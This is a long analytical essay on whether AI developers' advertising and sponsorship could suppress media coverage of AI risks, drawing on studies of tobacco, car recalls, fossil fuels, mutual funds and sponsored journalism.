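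A sponsor that knows whether trouble is coming would advertise only when it had something to hide. If that happens one year in ten, the outlet would charge ten times as much for that year as it would charge a sponsor that advertised every year. AI developers often learn about their models' failures before anyone else does, so an outlet has some reason to be wary of a developer that suddenly wants to buy a lot of ads.

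Beattie and colleagues also distinguish minor recalls from severe ones. If severe news does the sponsor enough harm and minor news does little, the sponsor pays only for silence about severe news. An AI show sponsored on these terms could mock its sponsor's chatbot every week and never mention loss of control, so jokes at a sponsor's expense are weak evidence of independence. A sponsor can also pay for fewer stories instead of none, which is harder to notice.

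### Where the model fits AI shows badly

Small advertising-funded AI shows look cheap to silence in this model, but several of its assumptions don't fit them. For example, the model assumes that the audience knows what an outlet would leave out. Anyone can check which car recalls a newspaper ignored, because the American road safety regulator publishes them all, but there is no such list of AI risks that a podcast should have discussed. A listener who never learns that a host dropped an episode won't leave because of it, so silence then costs the host even less than $5,000.

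The newspaper in the model also cares only about profit, but many people who make shows about AI have strong views on its dangers, and some would refuse any sum to keep quiet about them. Listeners who come for discussion of AI risk would also soon notice if it stopped, whereas those who come for news of start-up deals might not. If two podcasts had the same income, a sponsor would therefore probably have to pay more to silence the one about risk.

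The model has a single sponsor, while AI shows often carry ads from competing developers. Google might be glad to sponsor a show that criticises ChatGPT. In *Paying Positive to Go Negative*, Blasco, Pin and Sobbrio model advertisers that pay to conceal bad news about their products, and find that whether they succeed depends on how much they compete. Ellman and Germano (2004) are less hopeful about competition in *What Do the Papers Sell?*, pointing out that competitors sell similar things, so a report that puts people off smoking hurts every tobacco company. By the same reasoning, competition among AI sponsors should protect stories about one company's mistake better than stories about dangers that all advanced models share.

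If a sponsor and a host made a bargain, the host would publish less bad news about the sponsor than about similar companies, and the gap would be widest for the worst news. But a sponsor can influence coverage without any bargain.

### Withdrawing the advertising

In November 2012 the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, ran articles about accounts at the bank HSBC in Jersey. HSBC then suspended its advertising. In *Why I have resigned from the Telegraph*, Oborne (2015), the paper's former chief political commentator, writes that the Telegraph took about a year to win the advertising back, and that from early 2013 it discouraged critical stories about the bank. A former executive told him that HSBC was "the advertiser you literally cannot afford to offend". When Oborne wrote about HSBC closing the accounts of well-known British Muslims, the Telegraph didn't run the article.

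In February 2015 the BBC and the Guardian reported that HSBC's Swiss bank had helped rich clients evade tax. In *Was Peter Oborne right about the Telegraph's coverage of the HSBC scandal*, Ramsay (2015) counted the articles newspapers published online about it that week. The Telegraph ran 16, fewer than half as many as The Times, the Financial Times or the Independent, and fewer than a quarter as many as the Guardian or the Daily Mail. It also framed the story differently, with twelve articles about how the scandal reflected on politicians or their advisers, three about the tax authority, and only one about HSBC, which covered an apology by the bank's chief executive.

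The Telegraph denied that advertisers had any influence. In an editorial quoted in *Telegraph strikes back with pledge that no story is off limits* (Ponsford, 2015), the newspaper said it had followed its own judgement and its belief in free enterprise, and accused its rivals of hostility to business. Ramsay's count can't rule this out, since a pro-business newspaper might have treated the story the same way without HSBC's money. But the Telegraph presumably also believed in free enterprise in 2012, when it investigated the bank. Another possible explanation for some of the change is that the newspaper fired its editor in January 2014. The most direct evidence that advertisers had influence is Oborne's report that the chief executive, Murdoch MacLennan, agreed in a private meeting that advertising affected editorial decisions and said "it was not as bad as all that".

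HSBC's chief executive, Stuart Gulliver, told a UK parliamentary committee that the bank had already paid for the ads and had postponed them by some months. He said the decision was commercial, because nobody would buy a mortgage from an ad beside such coverage. He denied that the bank had ever pressured the Telegraph. Business Standard's *Too big to assail?* noted that Oborne produced no evidence that HSBC had intervened directly.

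Gulliver also said that HSBC spent £4.6 million a year on print advertising in Britain and that the Telegraph received the third-largest amount, which would be at most a third of the total, or about £1.5 million. In the year to August 2014, HSBC was only the 46th-largest advertiser in the national press, according to Ponsford and Turvill's *HSBC*. The account may have been bigger in 2012, and these figures leave out digital ads. But the Telegraph was profitable, so if Oborne is right, its managers gave way to an advertiser the paper could have survived without.

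It hardly matters to an editor whether HSBC meant to punish the Telegraph or just wanted to keep its ads away from critical coverage, because the newspaper lost advertising after criticizing the bank. When HSBC also paused its ads in the Guardian in 2015, the Guardian accepted the loss and published the story anyway.

A researcher can check when a withdrawal like this happened by looking for a critical story, a gap in the sponsor's ads, and perhaps thinner coverage once the ads return. A successful threat leaves much less evidence. Ellman and Germano consider advertisers that commit in advance to leave any outlet whose coverage goes beyond a certain limit. The outlets stay within it, so the advertisers never leave. If enough advertisers set such limits, competing newspapers can end up as cautious as a monopoly would be.

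Advertisers sometimes put such demands in writing. Ellman and Germano quote a letter in which Chrysler required a hundred newspapers and magazines to warn it in advance of any content, including on political and social issues, that someone could find "provocative or offensive". A similar clause in an AI developer's sponsorship contract would be much better evidence of sponsor influence than a count of episodes.

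### Silence that nobody asks for

*Concentration and self-censorship in commercial media* (Germano and Meier, 2010) shows how outlets could have a reason to withhold information about a product's dangers even if no advertiser complained. In the paper's model, companies spend a fixed share η of their sales on advertising and divide it among outlets by audience size. An outlet with a share s of the audience earns sηC(x) from ads, where C(x) is the companies' sales and x is the amount of damaging information outlets report. Reporting more damaging information reduces sales, and so reduces the outlet's advertising income.

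Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI companies sell $10 billion of products and spend 5% of it, $500 million, on ads. If critical reporting cuts their sales by 2%, their ad spending also falls by 2%, or $10 million. A podcast with a thousandth of the audience loses $10,000 of ad revenue, while a media group with 30% of the audience loses $3 million. The group has a much stronger reason to soften its coverage, which is why Germano and Meier find that self-censorship gets worse as fewer owners control more of the market.

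This reverses the earlier conclusion about small shows. A podcast with few listeners may be cheap to buy, but it has almost no reason to protect the whole AI industry's sales unless it gets an unusually large share of the industry's ads. Germano and Meier note that self-censorship becomes more likely at the outlets advertisers target, and AI developers seem to favour shows with technical audiences.

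A boss can also teach reporters to censor themselves. A former Telegraph journalist told Oborne that any mention of money laundering in stories about HSBC "was just banned". After a few such experiences, a reporter probably stops proposing these stories, so managers no longer need to ban them.

Silence of this sort leaves no evidence such as a letter or a gap in the advertising. The usual statistical method, which compares how an outlet treats its advertisers and other companies, can also easily miss it. *A Friendly Turn* (Focke, Niessen-Ruenzi and Ruenzi, 2014) used that method on 41 American newspapers. It found that companies that had advertised got softer coverage, mainly of bad news, but found no sign that newspapers flattered companies in the hope of future ads. That is some evidence against outlets courting sponsors in advance. However, if a newspaper played down a danger common to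 a whole industry, advertisers and non-advertisers would benefit alike, and the comparison would miss the effect. To find it, a researcher would have to compare large advertising-funded groups with subscription-funded outlets, which differ in many other ways.

### Access to interviews

A company can also reward or punish an outlet without spending money, by granting or refusing interviews. In 2019 the journalist Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI to write a profile for MIT Technology Review. The article, published in 2020, contrasted the company's claims of transparency with its secrecy. Hao said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that OpenAI then refused to talk to her for three years.

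Losing access to OpenAI didn't stop Hao from covering it. Hao told The Nerve about later writing a book on the company, which Hao hadn't expected to do at the time of the profile. A reporter without access can work from documents and former employees. An interview podcast has fewer alternatives, since its appeal often lies in hearing the people who run AI companies talk at length. If they stop coming, the host has to make a different show. The companies lose little by refusing interviews with a critic, because other hosts will interview their executives. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*, published in December 2026, describes an insular world of technology media whose members distrust journalists and are distrusted by them.

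Evidence of this kind of pressure would appear in guest lists. If a developer's executives stopped appearing on a show after one hard interview but still went on similar shows, that would suggest the developer was punishing the show, though a single absence could just be a scheduling conflict. It is harder to tell whether a host has softened their questions. One test is to compare how the host questions a company's current executives and people who have left the company and have no further interviews to offer.

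Fear of losing guests affects even shows that have never taken an AI company's money. This makes the effect of sponsorship hard to isolate, because the developers that buy ads on interview shows also supply the guests. If a sponsored show is gentle with Anthropic, the fair comparison is with an unsponsored show that also relies on Anthropic's researchers for interviews. If the show is compared with a newspaper instead, the host's fear of losing guests could be mistaken for the sponsor's influence.

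### Gratitude and friendship

Hosts may also go easy on a sponsor even if they don't fear it. Ellman and Germano cite Dyck and Zingales's suggestion that journalists slant news to "thank" sources for privileged access. A podcaster could feel similarly grateful to a company that sponsored the show when it had few listeners. A host can also be friends with a company's leader before the company pays for anything. This may have been the case at TBPN, where Altman had backed one host's first company years before OpenAI bought the show. A host who has spent months recommending a product may also find it awkward to call its maker reckless.

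If a host goes easy on a sponsor because of a bargain, the leniency should fade within months of the last ad. Leniency out of gratitude could last for years after the payments stop. Leniency out of friendship would depend on who works at the company, so a host might start going easier on a developer when a friend takes a job there. Researchers could look for both patterns in the archive of a long-running show, but they would need to know who the host's friends are, and hosts disclose friendships far less often than sponsorships.

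### Paying shows that are already friendly

A sponsor could greatly change the mix of what audiences hear by paying only the hosts it likes, without changing what any host says. Suppose five weekly shows are relaxed about AI risk and five are worried about it. If sponsors pay the relaxed hosts enough to make five episodes a week, and the worried hosts still make one, the relaxed shows' share of all episodes rises from half to five sixths.

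To detect this, a researcher has to track which shows across the whole market start, expand and close, and whether they had sponsors or large audiences first. Even a clear pattern wouldn't prove that the sponsor cared about opinions on AI risk. Beattie and colleagues found that carmakers spend more on advertising in places where people already own their cars, and AI developers may also be trying to reach customers.

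## Did advertising reduce coverage of dangers in other industries?

Advertising probably did reduce coverage of dangers in other industries. Studies of American magazines and newspapers have found that outlets with more advertising from an industry published less about its dangers or treated them more sceptically. The strongest evidence comes from studies of car recalls, which found a small effect. The tobacco studies found larger differences, but they do less to rule out the possibility that cigarette companies bought space in magazines that already had little interest in health.

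### Cigarettes

In 1978 the Columbia Journalism Review surveyed coverage of smoking and noted that magazines rarely reported its hazards. The exceptions were generally magazines that refused cigarette advertising, according to testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002. This pattern is consistent with advertising having reduced coverage, but magazines that refused cigarette ads on principle probably also wanted to warn their readers about smoking, and would have done so whether or not advertising influenced other magazines.

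*Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) tested whether cigarette ads reduced coverage of smoking's risks in 99 American magazines over 25 years, from 1959 to 1969 and from 1973 to 1986. In a given year, a magazine without cigarette ads had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on those risks, compared with 8.3% for a magazine with them. After adjusting for other influences on coverage, the study estimated that the odds of an article were 27% lower at magazines with the ads, but the margin of error ran from 58% lower to 30% higher, so this comparison alone doesn't establish any effect.

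The gap was wider at women's magazines, where the chances were 11.7% without cigarette ads and 5.0% with them. After statistical adjustments, the odds were 87% lower with cigarette ads, but the margin of error was very wide (31% to 98% lower). The unadjusted percentages imply odds only about 60% lower, so much of the estimate depends on the adjustments, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

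Warner and colleagues got a clearer result when they looked at the share of a magazine's advertising revenue that came from cigarettes. A magazine with the average share, 6%, was 38% less likely to cover the risks of smoking in a given year than one with no cigarette advertising (margin of error 18% to 55%). Each extra percentage point of cigarette revenue reduced the chance of coverage three times as much at women's magazines as at others. Simply comparing magazines with and without cigarette ads may have shown little effect because it grouped magazines that sold a single page to a cigarette company with those that relied on the industry.

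A US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect in 1971, during the gap in the sample from 1970 to 1972. The companies shifted their money to print, and their spending on newspaper and magazine ads rose from $64.2 million in 1970 to $157.6 million in 1971, according to TV Channels' *The Smoking Speedway* (1990). This helps with the problem of selection, because magazines gained the extra advertising because Congress had closed off television, not because they had been gentle about smoking. In an earlier study, Warner and Goldenhar found that magazines with cigarette advertising cut their coverage of smoking by 65% after the ban.

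This is better evidence of influence than a comparison between magazines that had always taken the ads and magazines that never had. But it isn't an experiment, because magazines could choose whether to accept the new money. Interest in smoking may also have faded once the argument over the ban ended.

#### Doubt about passive smoking

A magazine can also cover a danger and make it sound doubtful. *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (Kennedy and Bero, 1999) examined 272 articles published from 1981 to 1994, as scientists came to agree that breathing other people's smoke was harmful. Two readers independently judged whether each article gave the impression that passive smoking was a hazard, that the research was still controversial, or both.

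| Where the article appeared | Articles | Passive smoking is a hazard | The research is controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazines with tobacco ads | 53 | 68% | 72% |
| Magazines without tobacco ads | 39 | 95% | 31% |
| Newspapers with tobacco ads | 88 | 98% | 59% |
| Newspapers without tobacco ads | 92 | 91% | 72% |

The difference between the two groups of magazines is much too large to be due to chance. Four of the magazine articles were by people with disclosed ties to the tobacco industry, but these articles can't account for the difference. Even if all four appeared in magazines with tobacco ads and called the research controversial, leaving them out would lower the 72% only to 69%.

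A more serious problem is that Kennedy and Bero didn't adjust for the kind of magazine, though their sample ranged from health magazines to political ones. A health magazine is likely to refuse tobacco ads and trust medical research, while a political magazine that opposes regulation might accept the ads and doubt the research, without either decision causing the other.

The same doubts also appeared in newspapers that ran no tobacco ads. These papers called the research controversial slightly more often than papers with the ads did, but the comparison is weak because all 180 newspaper articles came from five large papers. Reporters quoted tobacco industry representatives in 52% of newspaper articles, compared with 12% of magazine articles. Kennedy and Bero suggest that newspaper reporters were following the custom of giving both sides. The industry encouraged this. A 1989 document describes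 plans to bring foreign scientists to American conferences, introduce them to reporters and brief editorial boards. A researcher who found a similar article in an AI newsletter would therefore have to consider whether the developer's press office, as well as its ads, had influenced it.

### Car recalls

Advertisers and readers often want the same coverage, which makes it hard to tell which of them an outlet is trying to please. If many people in a town drive Fords, Ford has a reason to advertise in the local newspaper, and the newspaper has a reason to print favorable articles about Ford even if it never thinks about the ads. Their interests conflict over recalls, which Ford would like the newspaper to ignore but the town's drivers want to read about because their cars may be unsafe. If the newspaper were only serving its readers, it would write more about Ford's recalls than a newspaper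 would in a town where most people drive Toyotas.

Beattie and colleagues used this conflict to test their model of how advertising suppresses coverage. They searched 115 American daily newspapers from 2000 to 2014 for articles containing "safety", "recall" and the name of one of the nine largest carmakers. They found about 13,600 articles, over a period with more than 1,800 recalls. In a given month, a newspaper had about a 7% chance of publishing a recall article about a given carmaker.

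Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers wrote less about a carmaker's recalls when it had bought more advertising from them. They compared each pair of newspaper and carmaker only with itself at other times, which removes any lasting difference between pairs, such as the popularity of Fords in a particular town. Without this adjustment, newspapers with more of a carmaker's ads wrote more about its recalls. The table shows the effect of doubling a carmaker's advertising over the previous two years.

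| Comparison | Change in the monthly chance of a recall article |
|---|---|
| All newspapers and carmakers together | +0.64 percentage points |
| Each pair with itself | −0.36 |
| The same, adjusted for local car ownership, size of recall and size of newspaper | −0.45 |
| The same, also adjusted for events that affected all newspapers in a given month | −0.19 |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would have concluded that advertising encourages critical coverage. Comparing AI podcasts that have sponsors with those that don't could mislead in the same way.

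Beattie and colleagues put the effect of doubling spending at 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, or 3% to 10% of the 7% base. The upper figure looks too high. Their largest coefficient is 0.65 points per unit of the natural logarithm of spending, and doubling spending raises that logarithm by 0.69, so the largest effect is 0.45 points, as shown in the table. The corrected range is about 3% to 6%.

Even 6% is a small effect at an average newspaper. By the table's last and most cautious estimate, if all nine carmakers doubled their advertising, a newspaper would miss about one month's recall coverage of one carmaker every five years. Spending by large advertisers had a stronger effect. A big increase of one standard deviation by one of them reduced the average newspaper's recall coverage by 24%.

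#### Which recalls went missing

The effect was more than twice as strong for recalls that involved important parts such as brakes, airbags and engines, and about three and a half times as strong for recalls of an above-average number of vehicles. Advertising therefore most reduced coverage of the recalls readers most needed to know about, so counting every recall equally would understate the harm.

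Beattie and colleagues tracked monthly newspaper coverage of 54 recalls, each involving more than a million vehicles. Newspapers that had recently received unusually heavy advertising from the carmaker covered the recall less than other newspapers did, and the gap was largest in the month after the recall. An editor may feel obliged to report the recall itself, but has more freedom over whether to investigate how long the company knew about the defect.

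Only ads that ran between six months and two years before the recall had a measurable effect on coverage. Newspapers were also more lenient toward carmakers that advertised steadily, even when those carmakers spent no more in total than others. These findings suggest that a lasting relationship influences editors more than a sudden burst of ads does. Carmakers didn't noticeably raise or cut their spending after a newspaper covered a recall, so they don't seem to typically respond as HSBC did when it suspended its Telegraph ads. However, advertisers have no reason to cut spending in retaliation if a newspaper already avoids offending them.

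#### Competition and money

In cities with more than two newspapers, the link between advertising and silence more or less disappeared, as the model predicts.

Competition for advertising had the opposite effect. Craigslist, a website with free classified ads, reached different parts of the United States at different times, so Beattie and colleagues could compare newspapers before and after it arrived. Carmakers' advertising had no clear effect on recall coverage before Craigslist arrived, but reduced it afterward. This happened only at newspapers that employed a manager for classified ads, which presumably had the most revenue to lose. This is some of the best evidence that financial trouble makes an outlet more willing to accommodate its advertisers.

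Ads in one newspaper didn't affect recall coverage at other papers with the same owner, and ads from competing carmakers didn't affect how a paper covered a recall. Small newspapers responded more to local car dealers than to manufacturers, which fits the idea that personal ties matter.

#### Deaths

Beattie and colleagues also looked for a link between recall coverage and fatal crashes. They write that more articles after a recall led to fewer deaths, but their estimates are less straightforward. In general, months with more recall articles about a carmaker had more deaths involving its cars, perhaps because crashes make news. This link was weaker after a recall but didn't reverse. Beattie and colleagues interpret the weakening as a sign that drivers learned about the defects and had them fixed.

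That may be right, but the analysis doesn't compare each state and carmaker pair with itself over time, as the main analysis does for newspapers. A carmaker popular in one state will have more ads, articles and crashes there. In the version published in 2021, Beattie and colleagues call the evidence on deaths "suggestive", which seems fair.

The finding on coverage is much firmer, and it held under many changes to the method. However, the search counted articles without judging their tone, and the advertising figures were estimates from newspapers' list prices. Carmakers also chose when to advertise, so something that changed over time at a particular newspaper could have affected both the ads and the articles. The data also can't show whether a manager blocked a story or a reporter never proposed it.

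### Fossil fuels and climate change

A great deal of evidence shows that oil companies advertise in respected news outlets. Much less of it examines what those outlets then report.

#### Studies of what newspapers wrote

Beattie has also studied climate coverage alone. In a 2017 version, summarised by Beattie and colleagues, advertising by carbon-intensive industries reduced the amount of climate coverage in 52 American newspapers and made its tone more sceptical. The published version, *Advertising and media capture* (Beattie, 2020), concentrates on carmakers and uses a better measure of their spending. It estimates how much each newspaper could expect to gain from a national change in a carmaker's advertising, based on how much that carmaker had advertised there before. If Toyota raised its advertising by a fifth nationwide, for example, a newspaper that used to run many Toyota ads could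 expect more new money than one that ran few. A newspaper's own climate coverage is unlikely to have influenced these estimates.

Beattie measured tone by comparing the phrases in newspaper articles with those in reports from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and from the Heartland Institute, which disputes the IPCC's conclusions. When a newspaper could expect more car advertising, its language became more like Heartland's. The published version finds only suggestive evidence that the number of articles fell, so the evidence for a change in tone is stronger. Counting phrases can still mislead, because a reporter who quotes a sceptic to refute him uses the sceptic's words.

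Another research project covers oil companies directly. According to *GFF project*, its data include newspaper and television advertising from 2006 to 2020 and about 200,000 newspaper articles on climate change. In *Lobbying in Disguise*, Carattini, Matter and Roesti (2026) conclude that companies with an interest in slowing climate action advertise more around elections, and that their advertising leads to less climate coverage and a more sceptical tone. In preliminary results from 2023, Carattini and colleagues also found less coverage of the link between hurricanes and global warming. This omission is subtle because a newspaper can leave out the link while still reporting every hurricane.

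The 2026 wording is causal, but a year earlier Carattini and colleagues wrote only that the advertising "is associated with" these differences. Caution is reasonable because oil companies respond to the news. Brulle (2019) found that media coverage and attention from Congress were the strongest influences on how much the major oil companies spent on promoting themselves. If they advertise more when climate change is in the news, a simple comparison would show more coverage alongside more ads, which would hide any silencing effect. The comparison could also exaggerate the effect on tone, because companies may buy ads during a fight over a climate bill, when reporters are already quoting more politicians who oppose it.

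#### Studies that show only that ads ran

In 2023 the climate news outlets Drilled and DeSmog examined hundreds of advertising contracts, ads and marketing materials from October 2020 to October 2023 for Drilled's report *Readers for Sale*. Reuters, Bloomberg, Politico, The Economist, the Financial Times, The Washington Post and The New York Times, the seven news organisations they investigated, all had studios that made promotional material for oil and gas companies. The New York Times earned more than $20 million from fossil fuel advertisers in those three years, including $13 million from the Saudi state oil company Aramco, according to The Intercept's *Leading News Outlets Are Doing the Fossil Fuel Industry’s Greenwashing*.

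The Intercept, which published the findings with its partners, says the independence of these outlets' journalists "is not in question". It objects that readers confuse the ads with reporting. Some of its examples are evidence against editorial influence. Bloomberg's studio made a video in which ExxonMobil's chief executive promoted carbon capture, while Bloomberg's own reporters revealed that the company planned to increase its emissions. The Washington Post took oil money, won a Pulitzer Prize for climate reporting and expanded its climate coverage. The ads could still have had a smaller influence, since the Post might have published even more without them.

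In 1970 Mobil, which later became part of ExxonMobil, began paying The New York Times to run opinion pieces under Mobil's name. It later spent a lot of time and money studying whether such pieces changed newspapers' editorials. Drilled calls the result debatable. The Nation's *Why Are ‘The New York Times’ and ‘The Washington Post’ Producing Ads* reports that Herbert Schmertz, the executive in charge, and his colleagues believed they had gained influence by the 1980s. They may have been right, but they also had to justify the programme to their employer.

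The most recent investigation is the closest in form to AI sponsorship because it covers podcasts. DeSmog's *NYT, WSJ Podcasts Promote Pro-drilling Ads by Top US Oil Lobby API* (2026) counted at least 155 ads by the American Petroleum Institute on newspaper podcasts between September 2025 and May 2026. The New York Times ran 85 of them, mostly on The Daily, and The Wall Street Journal ran 70 on an opinion podcast. The institute used the ads to ask listeners to support faster permits for energy projects. Only one of the three versions on these podcasts mentioned oil and gas directly, but a version for Ruthless, a conservative show, called for "abundant oil and gas".

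On 7 March, the institute's ads ran before and after an interview on The Daily with the environmental writer Rebecca Solnit, who blamed the fossil fuel industry for "holding us back". Sponsorship didn't keep a harsh critic of the industry off that episode. The New York Times told DeSmog that it doesn't let oil and gas companies sponsor its climate journalism or be the only sponsor of The Daily.

Comparing the number of ads with the number of articles is misleading. DeSmog's *UK Newspapers Publish More Ads for Polluting Products Than Climate Coverage* (2025) reports that the Financial Times carried no travel ads during the COP29 climate summit and published 55.7% of the summit coverage in the newspapers examined. This doesn't show that the absence of airline and cruise ads freed its reporters, because the Financial Times has many readers with money at stake in climate policy and would probably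 have covered the summit heavily anyway. An analysis in a U.S. House of Representatives document (2022) found that fossil fuel interests sponsored 30 of 48 editions of Punchbowl, a political newsletter, in the weeks before a congressional hearing on the oil industry. The sponsorships are good evidence of whom the industry wanted to reach, but not of what Punchbowl wrote.

### How closely these industries resemble AI

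| Industry | How settled is the danger? | One product or many? | How large is the advertiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Settled for smokers, and for passive smoking by the early 1990s | One product, with the same danger from every brand | 6% of advertising revenue at the average magazine |
| Cars | Settled, because a regulator publishes each recall | Many models, with each defect usually limited to one carmaker | About $100,000 a month from each carmaker at the average newspaper |
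| Fossil fuels | The science is settled, the remedies disputed | Several fuels and industries that share one danger | Over $20 million in three years at The New York Times |
| AI | Some harms well documented, catastrophic risks disputed | Many products and many kinds of harm | Anything from one ad slot to the whole outlet |

Uncertainty about AI's dangers makes a sponsor's influence harder to detect. Kennedy and Bero could fault a magazine for using the word "controversial" because scientists had largely stopped disagreeing about passive smoking. Researchers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, so an article that calls this risk controversial may be accurate, and an editor who leaves it out may have an honest reason. The older studies' methods would work better for documented harms such as fraud, because researchers can check what an outlet could have reported.

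No single industry is a good match for all AI risks. A dangerous flaw in one company's chatbot is much like a car recall, and researchers can compare how an outlet covers its sponsor with how it covers other companies. Loss of control is more like the danger of smoking, because it could involve any developer of advanced models. The tobacco studies are therefore a better guide to coverage of loss of control, but their designs are weaker than those of the car recall studies.

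Amazon's reported licensing fee to The New York Times is roughly three times the average annual income from fossil fuel ads that the Drilled and DeSmog investigation found for the newspaper. Licensing fees may affect coverage differently from ads, though, and none of these studies measured their effect.

For podcasts, a sponsor's share of revenue matters more than the amount. A show with ten equal sponsors gets 10% of its advertising income from each, which is more than the average magazine got from all cigarette companies combined. If hosts respond to that dependence as magazine editors seem to have, a single AI developer could have more influence over a small show than the whole tobacco industry had over a typical magazine. This extrapolates from magazines to podcasts, and a host with strong views on AI risk may be much harder to influence than an editor with no particular interest in smoking.

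## Which outlets gave way to advertisers, and which did not?

Three American personal finance magazines seem to have favoured their advertisers. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, found that the magazines were more likely to recommend a mutual fund if the company behind it had advertised with them. They found no such pattern at The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. The magazines depended much more on fund companies' advertising, which may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in size, reputation and the kind of article they published.

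### Mutual fund recommendations

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares or bonds. Funds suit research on advertiser bias because each has a public record of its returns and fees. With most products, a researcher can't tell whether favorable coverage comes from bias or taste. Reuter and Zitzewitz give the example of a muscle car magazine, which might carry General Motors ads and praise General Motors cars only because its readers and writers like muscle cars.

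Money magazine published an annual list of 100 recommended funds. A fund had a 3.0% chance of appearing on it if its company had spent over $1 million on ads in Money during the previous year, compared with 1.3% if the company hadn't advertised there. But companies with better funds may advertise more. Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore compared funds of the same type in the same month, and adjusted for past returns, fees, independent ratings, size and mentions in other publications. They also adjusted for each company's total ad spending, to isolate the effect of spending in that publication.

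| Publication | Share of ad revenue from fund companies | Effect of $1 million in ads on a fund's chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | From 0.08% to about 0.18% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | From 0.2% to about 0.4% |
| Money | 15% | From 0.5% to about 0.7% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | None found |
| The New York Times | 1.1% | None found |

The percentages are tiny because the magazines had thousands of funds to choose from. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that advertising accounted for eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's list and more than a fifth of the recommendations at Kiplinger's and SmartMoney.

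Neither of the magazines that also published negative reviews clearly spared its advertisers from criticism. This helps rule out the alternative explanation that ads make readers curious about a company and the magazine responds by writing more about it. In that case both praise and criticism should have increased, but only praise did. Companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were also more likely to appear on it than companies that didn't. But fund companies chose when and where to advertise, so Reuter and Zitzewitz call advertiser influence the most likely explanation without claiming it is certain.

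Reporters may have favoured advertisers without thinking about the ads. A former reporter at one of the magazines said that reporters often used a database to find several eligible funds, then chose partly by whether they knew someone senior there whom they could quote. Large advertisers made a point of meeting reporters when they visited the magazine on business.

#### The cost to readers

A fund grew by an extra 7% to 8% in the year after one of the magazines recommended it, so fund companies had good reason to want a recommendation. The recommended funds performed no better than average, but neither did the funds that the magazines would probably have chosen without advertising, so the favouritism itself cost readers little.

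That conclusion takes the magazines' general approach to investing as given. They emphasised past returns, though Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would have served readers better by listing the funds with the lowest fees. Reuter and Zitzewitz note that such a list would make dull journalism because it rarely changes. It might also make readers less responsive to ads for expensive funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz also quote an anonymous former fund reporter, who wrote that reporters privately "invest in sensible index funds". If advertising encouraged the magazines to keep favouring last year's winners, it cost readers much more than estimated. Similarly, an AI newsletter could compare developers' products without favouring its sponsor and still assume that everyone should adopt them quickly.

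### Sponsored articles

A sponsored article ties a newspaper to a company more closely than an ordinary ad does, because the newspaper's own studio produces it. One in The New York Times costs roughly $100,000 to $150,000, according to *Agenda-Cutting Versus Agenda-Building* (Vargo and Amazeen, 2021). Vargo and Amazeen collected about 2,700 sponsored articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between April 2014 and November 2019. Their abstract attributes 2,711 articles to 27 companies, but there were hundreds of sponsors, and only 27 were mentioned in the news often enough to be analyzed.

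For each of the 27 companies, Vargo and Amazeen counted weekly mentions in the three newspapers and, separately, in American online news as a whole. They used forecasting software to fit a trend to the counts, allowing for yearly patterns such as extra stories about IBM when it reports its earnings. The trend is a line made of straight pieces, which bends only where a bend clearly improves the fit. Vargo and Amazeen entered the dates of each company's sponsored articles as places where the line could bend. If a company had about 40 mentions a week until it published a sponsored article, and the number then began to decline, the line would bend downwards at that date, and they would count this as agenda cutting.

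Coverage fell in this way for seven companies in the three newspapers, including Netflix, Wells Fargo and Oracle, and rose for three. In online news as a whole, it fell for 14 companies and rose for two. Vargo and Amazeen describe the suppression as mild.

More companies lost coverage across online news than in the newspapers they had paid, which is odd because an outlet that received nothing has less reason to protect the sponsor. Vargo and Amazeen suggest that large companies buy sponsored content from many outlets at once, and that smaller outlets follow the leading newspapers. A simpler explanation is that companies buy sponsored articles when they are already in the news, and coverage then declines everywhere. Johnson & Johnson, which wasn't among the 27 companies, sponsored an article in The New York Times about ingredients in personal care products after the newspaper had reported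 on possible asbestos in its baby powder. Coverage of a scandal like that would eventually decline even if the company bought nothing.

The case of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, shows that timing is weak evidence of a sponsor's influence. Coverage of Huawei rose after its sponsored articles ended in May 2019, so the analysis recorded that the articles had increased coverage. Vargo and Amazeen point out that the US government had restricted sales of Huawei's equipment, which would explain the rise. They add that the sponsored articles might instead have held coverage down until they ended.

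Vargo and Amazeen didn't adjust for lawsuits, share prices or other events, and they counted articles without judging their tone. Motives can't be inferred from the counts, which would look the same whether an editor blocked a story, a reporter avoided the subject or the company did nothing newsworthy. One of the 14 companies is Dow Jones, whose name also appears in routine reports on the stock market index, so a fall in its mentions may be unrelated to how outlets treated the company.

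Focke and colleagues found that ordinary ads had the opposite effect on the amount of coverage. A company that spent $100,000 in an American newspaper over four weeks got about 11% more articles there the following week. Their comparison is stronger because it looks at how different newspapers covered the same company in the same week, so a lawsuit or product launch would affect coverage in all of them. Even after very bad earnings, advertisers got more articles, but those articles were less negative. Sponsored content may work differently from ads, but Vargo and Amazeen's result is too weak to show that it does.

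### Frauds and films

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined whether journalists were the first to expose 263 accounting frauds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed between 1987 and 2002. The press reported 75 of them before the SEC or the company announced anything, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). Miller found no evidence that advertising revenue influenced this coverage, according to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof* (2007).

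Miller's test was weak, however. As Reuter and Zitzewitz explain, Miller checked whether the press was less likely to break stories about companies in the 15 industries that advertise most. A bank that had never bought an ad would count as a likely advertiser if banks in general advertise a lot. Miller acknowledged that this could hide an effect.

The sample also leaves out any fraud that a newspaper ignored and the SEC never discovered. Most of the 75 early reports repeated what analysts or court documents had already revealed. Original reporting from largely private sources accounted for just over 10% of the 263 cases, or roughly 30, too few to show a moderate effect of advertising on investigations. Some of it depended on individuals, such as the columnist Herb Greenberg, who wrote five of the six stories that the San Francisco Chronicle broke.

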